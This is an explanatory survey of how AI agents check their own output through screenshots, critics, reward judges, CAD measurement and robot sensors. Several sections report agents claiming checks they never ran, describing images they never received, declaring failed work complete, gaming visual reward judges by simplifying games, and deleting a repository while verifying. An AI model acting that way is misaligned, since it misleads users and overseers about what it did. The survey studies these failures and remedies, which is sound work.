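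Checking anything that moves on its own, such as an animation, takes at least two screenshots. Zhang and colleagues told their viewing critic to take them at two well-separated moments, with waits of 2 and 15 seconds, and to conclude that the scene was frozen if the frames were identical. They also told it that one screenshot taken before any interaction doesn't verify behaviour. Two frames can still be too few, because a looping animation could be in the same position in both and look frozen, and a game that stutters can look the same in two frames as one that runs smoothly.

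### When feedback makes the work worse

When an agent repairs a fault it has found, the change can break something else. *Bowerbird* measured how often this happens by replaying the recorded edits of Qwen3.8-Max and rerunning all the checks after every edit that followed the first rendering or test of the site. Even in runs that ended well, 7.8% of these edits on static pages broke something that had worked. The share was 12.6% on interactive sites and 18.9% on full-stack sites. Rewriting a whole file at this stage broke a passing check 31.6% of the time.

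Between 71% and 85% of the harmful edits caused no increase in error messages. In one run, the agent reorganised the large section at the top of a product page and renamed a style class. An animation script relied on the old name, so the animation stopped, but the browser reported no error. The agent repaired it 15 steps later. If it had looked only at a still image of the section it had just reorganised, it might have approved the change because the layout looked tidy.

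These rates compound over a long task. If each edit to a full-stack site independently has an 18.9% chance of breaking something, the chance that five edits cause at least one break is 1 − 0.811⁵, or 65%. Of the successful full-stack runs, 62.8% contained such a break. So after a repair, an agent has reason to repeat the checks that passed before as well as the one that failed.

Improving one kind of quality can also damage another. In WebGen-Agent, interactive testing raised accuracy but lowered the appearance score from 3.6 to 3.4. Lu and colleagues suggest that functional repairs sometimes spoiled the layout. They recovered the loss by having the system store every version with its scores, return to the best earlier version after five failed steps in a row, and deliver the best version at the end.

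Checking everything can be worse than checking selectively. *ReDeck* has 237 checks for slides. When it ran all of them at every turn, it found more visual faults, but the repairs introduced new geometric faults. A schedule that ran only selected checks kept the slides more stable.

Feedback can also be wrong or useless. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) studied models that edit diagrams written in TikZ, a drawing language, and receive comments from a visual verifier. Most incorrect comments described things that weren't in the picture or the instruction, or were based on a misreading of the instruction. Some comments didn't address the user's request and covered only other flaws in the diagram. Edits were perfect only when the feedback gave guidance, kept to the request, and was precise and complete. By that standard, "The banner covers the Pay button, so move the banner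 above the order table" would be much better feedback for the shop's agent than "The checkout page looks unbalanced."

Even a correct check can do harm if it changes what it tests. Zhang and colleagues describe a command-line task in which an agent had to set up a system that publishes a website from a code repository. When prompted to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the part that published the site. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but failed the task. The same model passed when it was not told to verify. Kimi-K2.7-Code, told to recheck the same task, left its test content on the live branches. The critics' instructions limited this danger by prohibiting changes to the work and requiring temporary files to go in a separate folder.

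A critic can also find a real problem too late for the agent to fix it. GLM-5.2's critic correctly found that a program didn't finish cleaning up after a user cancelled its tasks, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before completing a repair.

### More looking is not always better

In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang and colleagues let nine models decide when to check their websites on screen. The models made between 0.35 and 1.51 checks per coding step, but those that checked more didn't clearly complete more of the requirements. The best model met only 38.78% of them, weighted by difficulty. Because the study compares different models, it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies how often a single model checks.

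Wang and colleagues attribute this to agents repairing the immediate fault without asking whether they have misunderstood the request. The benchmark simulates users who give incomplete, rambling, vague or contradictory instructions. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, asked for clarification roughly once per 100 tasks. It met 53.7% of the requirements when the user rambled but only 26.5% when the user left out details. Rendering failures such as overlapping text were fairly rare, at 2.2% to 12.9% depending on the model, so a tidy page did not show that the agent had understood the request.

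*Bowerbird* offers a better comparison because it followed one model through training. The model first imitated demonstrations by a stronger model that had a short list of rules. One rule was to compare the page with the design and stop after a few focused rounds. The model then practised without the rules, with rewards for progress and a small penalty for each step. Finally, the researchers put the rules back into the trained model's instructions to see whether they still helped.

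| Version | Looked after the last edit | Four or more rounds of screenshots and edits | Tool calls per task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.6% | 2.1% | 101 | 57.7 |
| After imitation | 71.0% | 67.9% | 267 | 70.4 |
| After practice with rewards | 68.4% | 34.7% | 159 | 78.2 |
| The same, with written rules | 89.1% | 49.2% | 208 | 77.4 |

The score rose by 20.5 points as the model went from rarely to usually looking at its result, but training also changed how it studied the design, prepared images and wrote code, so the gain can't all be credited to looking. The later rows give clearer evidence. Practice halved the share of runs with many rounds of screenshots, yet the score rose by another 7.8 points. The written rules then made the model look more often, but its score fell slightly overall, rising by 2.2 points on static pages and falling by 3.1 on interactive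 sites.

Training may also explain why some agents benefit from inspecting their own work and others don't. *Seeing is Improving* (2026) trained a model to arrange text in a design, render the result, look at it and revise it. Without a separate critic, the model beat several methods that worked from code alone. The task suited visual checking because no set of rules fully captures whether a layout is balanced and readable. But the model had also been trained to use what it saw, whereas the agents in VisualBench were only told to look.

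## Whether a reported visual check can be trusted

If the shop owner tells the agent to look at the checkout page, the agent may report that it looked and that the Pay button is visible. The owner can't tell from the report whether this is true. The agent may never have opened the page, or it may have described a screenshot it never received. Separately, if developers train an agent using a model's verdicts on screenshots, the agent may learn to get good verdicts instead of serving customers.

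### Claims of having looked

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of whether models admit that they can't see an image. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done. The rate was 87% for o3, an older reasoning model, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model's rate was also lower when browsing tools were broken (11%, compared with 61% for o3) and on coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't overcome (17%, compared with 47%). OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because an image was missing or a tool returned only errors, and rewarded it for admitting this.

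More recent models still make false claims about their checks. In a case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 audited the security of a payment service and told the user it had read the full source code. According to the log, it had opened 41 of the 100 files. It reported none of the four defects the researchers had planted, three of which were in files it never opened. This audit involved text, but an agent can just as easily claim falsely that it looked at every page of a website.

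*AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of their work. The logs contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure, so an admission of failure seems much more credible than a claim of success. Six of the nine came from tasks that required building something new. In four of those six, the agent wrote that its code worked or that it had verified it, but that code had never run in its final form. A visual check can go out of date in the same way. The shop's agent might take a screenshot, see the Pay button, and then add the banner that covers it.

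### Pictures that never arrived

Models can also describe pictures they never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) calls such a description a mirage and reports that it looks no different from one based on a real image. Models tend to describe a picture that would justify their answer, even when they got the answer from the wording of the question or general knowledge. A detailed description of the checkout page is therefore poor evidence that the model saw it.

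*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that training leads these models to fill in a likely picture from the question when the real one is missing. If the question alone usually predicts the answer, a model that ignores the picture does almost as well in training as one that uses it. For 46.1% of questions across ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. The training data also contain no examples with a missing or mismatched image, so the model doesn't learn to notice these problems.

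Most checkout pages have a visible Pay button, so a model that imagined the page would probably report that the button was there even if it wasn't. The paper argues that imagined images lean towards noteworthy findings because people tend to collect pictures that show them. A model asked to look for faults might therefore also invent one.

*WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent being trained to write web pages mentioned checking more often while using its screenshot tool in fewer runs. This happened in one phase of training, when the agent was doing worse at copying pages from screenshots. The share of runs in which it used the tool fell from 79.8% to 66.9%, while its use of the word "check" rose from 60.1 to 85.3 times per 10,000 words and "look" rose from 63.2 to 125.3.

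In one of these runs, the agent repeatedly cropped the reference picture and opened the resulting file, even though the software returned a notice each time that it had omitted the image. The agent's final page still contained the placeholder content it had started with.

### Tying each finding to a recorded viewing

One remedy is to count only the checks recorded in the agent's log, whatever the agent says it checked. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a check only if the agent obtained outside evidence after producing the work, for example by running the program or inspecting the output file, so it excludes remarks that the work "looks correct".

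Zhang and colleagues' critics did slightly better on VisualBench when they had to view the result. The critic must also list each requirement with the test it ran and what the test showed. If the critic can't run the decisive test, it must report the requirement as unverified. Sun and colleagues show the screenshots or stored data behind each of VeriCUA's verdicts, including one that refuted an agent's false report of success.

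For the checkout page, a useful record would include the screenshot, the page's address, the window size and the version of the code. A program could then reject any finding based on a screenshot older than the last edit. It would also have to confirm that the image had reached the model. A list of commands isn't enough to confirm this, because in the WebCoder run the commands to crop the picture had all succeeded.

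An agent may also receive the wrong image. *Can an Agent Trust Its Own Zoom?* (2026) studies agents that examine scanned microscope slides by enlarging parts of them. Such an agent may receive a corrupted view and answer without noticing, which the paper calls a silent failure. A program called ZoomTrace compares each enlarged view with the slide and withholds it if it doesn't match the place the agent asked for. The comparison takes half a second, after about eight seconds of preparation. ZoomTrace doesn't prevent every silent failure, because it lets through views that it can't verify.

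A record can also mislead if the tool's reply leaves out something important. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested 40 tool replies in two versions, one with an important disclosure and one without it. Agents made far fewer unsupported claims with the fuller version. Verifiers that had accepted a claim based on the shorter reply changed their verdict in most cases when they saw the fuller one.

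Screenshot tools can also make a reported check misleading. In WebCoder's environment, if the latest code fails to build, the screenshot shows an older version of the page. A log entry containing only "screenshot saved" would then support the false claim that the agent had checked its latest code, so the entry should include the build result.

Even a complete record proves that the right picture reached the model, but not that the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found signs of mirages in models' internal activity, but most developers who use a commercial model can't inspect that activity. They could instead ask the model for a detail it is unlikely to guess, such as the exact wording at the bottom edge of the window, and compare the answer with the page's text. On the checkout page, the right answer would be the banner's text.

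### When a visual score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several versions of a page, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce pages like the higher-scoring ones. Any fault the judge misses can become more common in the model's pages, because avoiding it doesn't raise the score.

In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write small browser games. One model played each game for up to eight turns, and a judging model scored the screenshots taken before and after each action. A final judge combined these results into a score out of 100. They tested the trained model on new games and on WebGen-Bench, a set of ordinary websites.

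| Training reward | Website accuracy | Game appearance | Game function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Judge that plays the game | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With reference screenshots from the original model's pages | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| With reference screenshots from GPT-5.5's pages | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| With GPT-5.5's references and extra credit for code that worked | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

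With the judge alone, the websites and games worked better, but the games looked much worse. A developer who measured only website accuracy would have seen an improvement.

Wang and colleagues explain that the model raised its score by simplifying the design or leaving out features. A plain game with a few reliable controls is easier to get right, and the judge was not sensitive enough to what was missing.

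Under the scoring formula, simplifying a game could raise its total score even if the judge noticed some of the lost detail. Reliable interaction counted for 20% of the score and the look of the screenshots for 15%. If a simplified game gained 20 points for reliability and lost 20 for looks, with everything else equal, it would gain 4 points and lose 3, ending one point ahead. The final judge also received only the earlier judges' scores and written comments, with no pictures, which may have made a gradual loss of detail harder to notice.

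The reference screenshots closed much of this loophole. Before training, either the original model or another one built a reference version of each game. During training, a judge compared the best screenshot of the new game with the best one of the reference and subtracted a penalty if the new game looked clearly worse. In the example above, a penalty of 10 would put the simplified game nine points behind. A game that looked better than its reference got no bonus, so the comparison didn't reward added decoration.

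Using the original model's own pages as references was enough to restore the appearance score, although some results worsened later in training. Using GPT-5.5's pages gave steadier results. With either set of references, the gain in game function shrank from 4.4 points to about 1 or 2, so some of the original gain may have come from making the games simpler. Function recovered when the researchers also gave extra credit to the parts of the code that had run during successful actions.

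The Qwen Team's model exploited its judge in almost the opposite way, by writing longer and longer code. So it would be hard to prevent such exploits with a general rule for or against simple pages.

### Giving the agent the renderer that scores it

WebCoder's reward comes from the finished page, so the agent earns nothing by claiming to have checked it. A separate verifier builds the project and opens it in a browser. If the page doesn't build or display, the reward is zero. Otherwise, apart from a small penalty for running out of time, the reward is

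0.6 × fixed checks + 0.4 × visual judge

For page-copying tasks, the fixed checks compare the page's pixels with the reference. For written requests, they search the page's text for the required sections and count their contents. The visual judge grades a screenshot for qualities such as layout and design. In one copying task, the best attempt scored 0.920 on pixels and received a 1 from the judge, for an overall reward of 0.952. The worst attempt, which moved the sections further apart and stretched a picture of a phone, scored 0.659 on pixels and received an overall reward of 0.765.

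The agent has a command, webshot, that builds the page and takes a screenshot. Its instructions describe this as "the same renderer that scores your work", so the agent sees the same fonts and layout as the judge and can notice a missing picture or a blank page before it finishes. If the two used different browsers, training might penalize the agent for a fault it couldn't see.

The agent and its judge may miss the same errors. If the renderer uses only one window width, neither will notice a price table that runs off the edge of a phone screen. The agent could also learn to make pages that look right only in webshot. Reference tests have a similar weakness because they draw both pages in one browser.

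A judge can use the same renderer as the agent without sharing everything else with it. Dou and colleagues hide the checklist from the agent. *3DCodeFactory* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a visual judge to select training examples of 3D modelling, also checks the work in the software where the agent built it. But its judge chooses its own views by moving the camera and zooming in, so an object that looks right only from the front is likely to fail. For web pages, a judge could similarly vary the window size and fonts.

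WebCoder's training judge doesn't click anything either. It estimates from the screenshot whether the page works, and this estimate makes up about 7% of the reward for written requests. *WebVibe* bases half the reward on whether the page works, which it tests by operating the page. The other half depends on how closely the page looks like the reference, including after each action. Any state that the verifier can't reach scores zero. Testing a page by using it is slower and more expensive than judging a screenshot. In the browser game study, evaluating 80 games took about 40 minutes and cost about $27, and training required 40 such rounds.

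Dou and colleagues also measured how consistently their judge graded the same screenshot. The typical variation was 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, and taking the median of three grades reduced it to 0.019. The less random reward can still be wrong, because a judge can miss the same fault every time. Training can exploit a consistent error like this more easily than a random one.

### Whether people agree with the judge

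Wang and colleagues compared their game judge's scores with those of researchers on the team. The researchers used more than 70 pages made by seven or eight models and scored each page without knowing which model had made it. A correlation of 1 would mean that a judge's scores rose and fell exactly in line with the researchers' scores.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the source code | 0.07 |
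| The same, with screenshots and a task checklist | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, using the page | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, using the page | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, using the page | 0.84 |

Judges that used the page agreed with people far better than those that didn't. But GPT-5.6 Terra was also the judge whose rewards, when used for training, made the games look worse. It could tell good pages from bad ones across models of very different ability, yet it missed or undervalued the decline in appearance that training caused. The human scores came from members of the research team, who followed a simplified version of the judge's criteria. The study includes no human scores for the games before and after the reference screenshots were added, so the evidence that their appearance worsened and then recovered comes from another automated evaluator.

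Dou and colleagues asked professional annotators with web development experience to compare finished pages made by WebCoder and the model it started from on 40 tasks, without telling them which model had made which page. On the same tasks, a judge that operated the pages had found that WebCoder met 72.8% of the requirements and the original model met 64.8%. The annotators preferred WebCoder's page on 13 tasks and the original model's on 10, and called the other 17 ties. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that people would notice the improvement.

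But the annotators saw only screenshots, so they could have missed improvements in how the pages worked. They disagreed mainly about interactive requirements, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly. The automated judge could test these. On one page, it changed the number of postcards in an order to 499 and found that the price, which should have been $344.31, appeared as "$344.30.9999999992724".

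## Checking manufactured parts and robot actions

A screenshot of a web page is close to what the customer will see. When an agent designs a bracket or a robot screws a cap onto a vial, the user gets an object or the effect of an action. Pictures can show the bracket's shape and the cap's position, but the bracket must also fit its rod and the cap must keep the liquid in, which people usually check by hand. Until somebody makes the bracket, any picture of it is a render, which software draws from the design file. After that, a camera can photograph the bracket itself.

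### Measuring the design file

In computer-aided design (CAD), an agent builds a 3D model by writing a program or operating design software, then saves it in a file that other software can read. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this and other engineering work, with 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs. The tasks include designing parts, circuits and buildings, simulating loads and planning how to machine a part. When an agent finishes, a checking program reopens its files and measures them. For example, it may check that a part's outline matches the required one within a tolerance of 0.005 to 0.08 mm, or that a bolt hole contains no more than 0.1 mm³ of leftover material.

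Seven models attempted 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 44.7 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. All seven scored zero on 129 tasks. Agents often ran out of turns while operating the software with a mouse, and they rarely managed to carry a design through several programs. But when the two best models failed, they usually declared the work complete even though their files didn't pass the checks. This happened in 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's.

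Gao and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they can look at their work. Agents that worked through typed commands had a tool for opening image files, including renders of their unfinished models. Three AI models did 60 tasks that came with a reference drawing and 60 that didn't, once with the tool and once without. The drawing was part of the task message, so the agents could see it even without the tool.

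| Tasks and tool | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drawing, tool off | 66.7 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| With a drawing, tool on | 68.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| No drawing, tool off | 48.1 | 33.3 | 31.5 |
| No drawing, tool on | 41.5 | 36.6 | 26.5 |

Averaged over the three models, the tool made almost no difference on tasks with a drawing (48.4 without it and 48.3 with it). On tasks without a drawing, where agents could use the tool only to view their own renders, the average fell from 37.6 to 34.9. One task is worth at most 1.7 points, so each change in the table amounts to between one and four tasks and could be due to chance.

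Gao and colleagues conclude that a render helps an agent check the shape of a feature but not its exact dimensions, and that it can prompt unnecessary revisions. On the tasks with a drawing, Kimi K3 solved two more tasks with the rendering tool but failed five that it had solved without it. The scores don't separate errors of shape from errors of size, so they don't test this explanation directly, but an earlier experiment gives it some support.

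In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models build 200 parts from written descriptions, then ran small programs that measured each part. With detailed descriptions, GPT-5.2 got 48.0% of the parts entirely right when its only feedback was error messages. Renders from four sides raised this to 48.5%. When the model instead wrote and ran its own measuring tests, it got 50.0% right, or 51.5% if it also printed measurements while building. The same two steps took Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 58.0% to 59.0% and then 62.5%. Claude may have gained partly because it also wrote the benchmark's tests, which its own tests probably resembled.

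Those tests agreed with people fairly well. Five people judged 125 of the finished parts against their descriptions. When a part that most of them accepted was compared with one that most rejected, the tests scored the accepted part higher 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a vision-language model's score based on renders.

The agent in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) can request 21 views of its design, including six close-ups and three see-through views that show how internal parts fit together. These reveal features that an ordinary view hides, but the agent still has to judge sizes by eye.

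### A hole that is 0.3 mm too small

Suppose a customer wants a plastic wall bracket, 120 mm wide, to hold an 8 mm steel rod. The hole should be 8.2 mm across to leave 0.2 mm of clearance. The finished hole is 7.9 mm across, so the rod won't go in.

The agent first checks whether the design file is valid. The file opens in other software and contains a single closed solid with one hole in the right place, but it would pass these checks whether the hole was 7.9 mm or 8.2 mm.

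The agent then looks at a render. If the bracket fills an image 1,200 pixels wide, each millimetre takes up 10 pixels, so the hole is 79 pixels wide instead of 82. The agent has no correct picture to compare it with, and might miss the three-pixel difference even if it had one. The best model in *DiffSpot* missed three in five small changes even though it could see both versions of the page.

The agent can measure the hole in the file with one query. If it typed the wrong diameter, the query returns 7.9 and the agent can correct it. A check for leftover material would also catch the error, because a hole 10 mm deep would contain about 38 mm³ too much plastic, far above the 0.1 mm³ that EngiWorld allows. In a similar case from one EngiWorld run, GPT-5.6 Sol designed a mount for a thermal camera and declared the work complete, but the checking program found 3.70 mm³ of material left in a mounting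 hole.

But a printer can make a bad part from a correct file. If it lays the plastic 0.15 mm too far into the hole all the way round, a hole drawn at 8.2 mm comes out at 7.9 mm. Querying the file still returns 8.2 mm, and the render looks perfect. The file and render are the same for a good bracket and a bad one, so no further work on the file can tell them apart. A person, or a machine with the right instrument, has to measure the printed hole or try the rod in it.

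The trial fit shows whether the rod fits, which is what the customer cares about, and it needs no equipment except the rod. The agent can also use a measurement to work out how to fix the fault. If this printer makes holes 0.3 mm too small, the agent can draw the next one at 8.5 mm.

### Why a simulation isn't the machine

Whether a clock or a winch works depends on how its parts push against each other as they move, so measuring the parts isn't enough to check it. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents design 46 kinds of mechanism and tested the designs in a physics simulation. One gripper picked up its first object, but the object tipped over when the gripper released it, so the next attempt missed it. The simulation recorded a grip force of 0 newtons on that attempt, where the task required at least 10. A render of the gripper at rest would not have shown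 the problem. The agent widened the gripper's pads and the object's support, and the second grip then reached 14.4 newtons.

In one comparison, the researchers removed the designing agent's access to images. GPT-6 Astra's designs then passed on 20 of the 46 tasks, down from 22 with images, and Grok 4.6's passed on 18 instead of 19. The totals fell much further when the researchers removed the detail from the test results, so that the agents learned only whether each test had passed or failed. Grok's fell to eight and Astra's to zero, partly because Astra stopped some runs early. The image comparison is weak evidence of how useful sight could be, though, because the agents seldom looked at renders even when they could.

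A simulation is still a calculation from the design file and a set of assumptions. Somebody has to choose a value for friction, and the real surfaces may be rougher than assumed. To save computing time, the simulator can replace a pair of gears with a formula for how one turns the other, without calculating how their teeth touch. A badly cut tooth could then jam the real machine while the simulated one runs smoothly. Zhang and colleagues list friction, manufacturing tolerances, misaligned assembly and variations in material among the factors that can determine whether real parts slide, engage or jam. They printed and filmed several of the mechanisms only as examples, so their study doesn't measure how often designs that pass the simulation also work when built.

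They suggest measuring prototypes to correct the simulator's assumptions, then testing each design over a range of plausible values. For the bracket, if the printer is known to be off by up to 0.3 mm either way, the agent would simulate holes from 7.9 to 8.5 mm. The rod would jam in the smallest holes, so the agent would learn before printing that an 8.2 mm hole leaves too little margin. A render can't reveal this problem because it contains no information about the printer.

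### Watching the printer

A camera can check the real object while the machine is still making it. *Defect Mitigation for Robot Arm-based Additive Manufacturing Utilizing Intelligent Control and IOT* (2025) describes a robot arm that prints in plastic, photographs the result and repairs the holes it finds. In a test on a flat, 100 mm square sample with 49 holes of 2 mm, it found and repaired them all.

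One pixel of the system's picture covers about 0.67 mm, and the system may miss smaller defects. The bracket's error of 0.15 mm on each side of the hole is less than a quarter of a pixel. The developers also still have to teach the system to tell intended holes from defects, so it might fill in the bracket's hole for the rod. This is the oracle problem again, because the picture doesn't show whether a hole should be there.

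Vision-language models have trouble with quantities here too. In *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing* (2025), researchers trained one on close-up pictures of a printer's nozzle. Its error in estimating the flow of plastic as a number eventually stopped falling, even with more training. The researchers consider this a general limitation of such models.

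A camera also records only the surface. *Integrating Machine Learning with Multimodal Monitoring System Utilizing Acoustic and Vision Sensing* (2025) recommends adding acoustic sensors to monitor a process in which a laser melts metal as a machine deposits it. These sensors can register changes that a camera doesn't show.

### Judging a robot from its video

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to judge from a recording whether a robot completed a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, much as other models are used to judge computer tasks from screenshots. They use these judgments to train robots, compare versions and decide when a robot should try again.

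*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how reliable such verdicts are. The researchers collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets, 12 of them recorded with real robots, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of successes it recognises and the percentage of failures it recognises, so guessing scores 50%.

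Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 77%. Results depended heavily on what the judge had to see. The best model reached 95% on a dataset of grasping and placing errors, but no model exceeded 60% on a dataset of assembly work, where success often depends on whether two parts have really joined. The average on the assembly dataset was 52%.

The researchers read a small share of the errors, mainly those of one model, Gemma 4. These examples illustrate what goes wrong but don't show how common each error is.

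Contact between parts can be hidden or tiny in an image. A peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks almost the same as one that is fully in, and the difference may cover a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace.

A picture flattens depth, so an object behind a gripper can appear to be inside it. In one attempt to put grapes in a box, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views but judged the attempt a success.

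When the evidence was unclear, the model tended to pass the attempt. It passed one in which the robot carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway. When a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the model's output described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

Longer reasoning didn't prevent these errors. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Cropping the video to the place where the outcome was decided raised Gemini's average from 77.3% to 79.7%, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Gemini still reached only 59.1% on the assembly dataset. Enlarging the picture makes a small gap easier to see, but not if the robot's hand covers it.

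Newer models and models trained for the job may do better, but their scores often fall in unfamiliar settings. *Guardian* (2025) presents a specialised judge that recognised 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones in its developers' tests, an average of 83.5%. In Navasardyan and colleagues' wider collection, Guardian averaged 63%. Another specialised judge had a published accuracy of about 81%, but four-fifths of the attempts in that test were failures, so calling every attempt a failure would have scored 80%. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, it identified all 30 failures but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures.

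In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained the more recent judge on about 52,000 recordings. It reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by a familiar model of robot. For robots and laboratories it hadn't seen, it scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the model Chen had started from (90.0%).

The same drop appears in simulated chemistry laboratories. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots handling glassware and deliberately introduced faults. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, judged 47% to 60% of the recordings correctly. A model trained on such recordings judged 90.8% correctly, but 71.0% when both the objects and the surroundings were new. It was trained only in simulation, so its accuracy could be lower still with real glass and liquids.

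### What force and touch can add

Some of the hardest recordings in FailBench came with force measurements, which the judges didn't receive. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025), a University of Liverpool study, compared these kinds of evidence directly. A robot screwed caps onto sample vials and put a rack of vials into a holder. For each sensor, a separate small model judged the outcome from that sensor's data. The force sensor at the robot's wrist measured pushes and twists, and the touch sensors in its fingers recorded how their soft surfaces deformed. The table shows how often each model was right in about 50 trials of each kind.

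| What the robot had to check | Camera | Force | Touch | Sensors combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cap sits straight on the vial | 88% | 96% | 82% | 94% |
| The cap is tight | Not used | 94% | 76% | 100% |
| The rack is in its holder | 90% | 94% | Not used | 91% |

The researchers didn't use the camera to check tightness because even people couldn't tell a tight cap from a loose one in its pictures. For the other two checks, the camera was useful but less accurate than the force sensor. The camera's accuracy was 98.8% on stored test pictures of caps but fell to 88% on the working robot, where some caps were only slightly out of place.

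Fakhruldeen and colleagues conclude that combining sensors works better than using one. Their figures support this for tightness, but in the other two rows, adding the weaker sensor to force gave slightly worse results than force alone. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance.

Force readings can mislead as well. *CoTacWAM* (2026) points out that a plug meets strong resistance both when it reaches the end of its socket and when it hits the panel beside it. A single reading can't distinguish the two, so the system also uses recent changes in force and movement. If the plug slid forward before the resistance rose, it probably went in.

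A peg disappears from the camera's view as it enters its hole, so the robot in *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (2025) asks a vision-language model about the picture and also checks whether its arm has reached the expected position. Checking the position alone wouldn't be enough, because the arm can reach the right place after dropping the peg. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) uses vacuum pressure to judge how secure a suction grip is when the camera can't show it.

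These signals also help a robot do the work. In *ContactDP* (2026), a robot plugged in three sizes of electrical connector. With vision alone, it succeeded in 40.0% to 70.4% of attempts, depending on the connector. Adding force readings raised this to between 87.4% and 93.2%, and adding touch raised it to at least 95.8%. The experiment did not test whether the robot could check its own work, but a robot that needs force readings to find the socket will probably also need them to detect that the plug is in.

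### When a mistake can't be undone

If a mistake is easy to reverse, the next step can serve as the check. For example, if the customer tries the rod and it doesn't fit, the agent can print another bracket. But if the installer is going to glue the bracket to the wall, someone has to try the rod in it first.

Whether a judge is worth using depends on how much time each error wastes. Suppose a robot attempts a task 1,000 times and fails 100 times. A judge with Guardian's accuracy, which recognises 76% of failures and 91% of successes, catches 76 failures, misses 24 and wrongly stops the robot 81 times. If a missed failure and a wrong stop each waste two minutes, the judge saves 152 minutes and wastes 162, so the robot would do better without it. If each missed failure instead ruins eight hours of laboratory work, the judge saves 608 hours and wastes the same 162 minutes. The 24 failures it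 misses still ruin 192 hours of work, which would easily justify adding a force sensor that caught half of them.

Wang and colleagues argue that laboratory errors are often hard to undo. A robot can pick up a cup it has knocked over, but a slightly misplaced pipette can contaminate a sample and invalidate all the steps that follow. Because a verdict after such an error comes too late to help, they also had their model watch simulated robots during the task and send corrections. With these corrections, one robot controller succeeded at pouring in 12 of 25 attempts (48%), up from eight (32%).

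A judge that intervenes during an action needs a rule for when to stop it. The detector in *CoTacWAM* waits until signs of failure have lasted for a set time, so that a brief bump doesn't interrupt normal work. A short delay does little harm with a plug and socket, but with an open flask of acid it would make sense to shorten the wait and accept more unnecessary stops.

In the vial experiment, the robot sealed the vial in 22 of 25 complete runs. In two of the three failures, it judged the cap tight when it wasn't. That error rate may be acceptable for salt water, but Fakhruldeen and colleagues warn that a badly capped vial could expose people to toxic chemicals and possibly kill them. For toxic samples, the robot could be set to move the vial only if force and touch readings both indicated a tight cap. It would then retighten some caps that were already sealed, and it could still pass a cap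 with crossed threads if both sensors gave the same wrong reading.

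## Checking output for people who listen or use screen readers

If agents should check their work in the form users perceive, a screenshot of a checkout page is the wrong form for a blind customer, and text may be close to the right one.

### From the accessibility tree to speech

A screen reader is a program that presents an interface as synthesised speech or on a braille display, which raises pins under the user's fingers. It takes the name, role and state of each element from the accessibility tree and combines them into a phrase. For a ticked gift-wrapping box, the phrase might be "Gift wrap, checkbox, checked". The user can read straight through the page, press Tab to move to the next control, or jump between headings.

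Suppose the shop's basket has a dustbin icon beside each product, and the agent wrote each icon as a button containing only a drawing. The buttons look right in a screenshot, and a VLM would probably recognise them as delete buttons. But the drawing has no text, so the accessibility tree lists each button without a name. A customer using a screen reader hears only "button" for each product and can't tell what it does.

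A program can find this fault by listing all buttons with empty names. The agent could pass that check by naming every button "Remove", but the customer still wouldn't know which product each one removes. "Remove blue shoes" is clear. "Remove blue canvas shoes from your basket" is also clear in speech, but it has 41 characters, one more than a 40-cell braille display can show at once without abbreviations.

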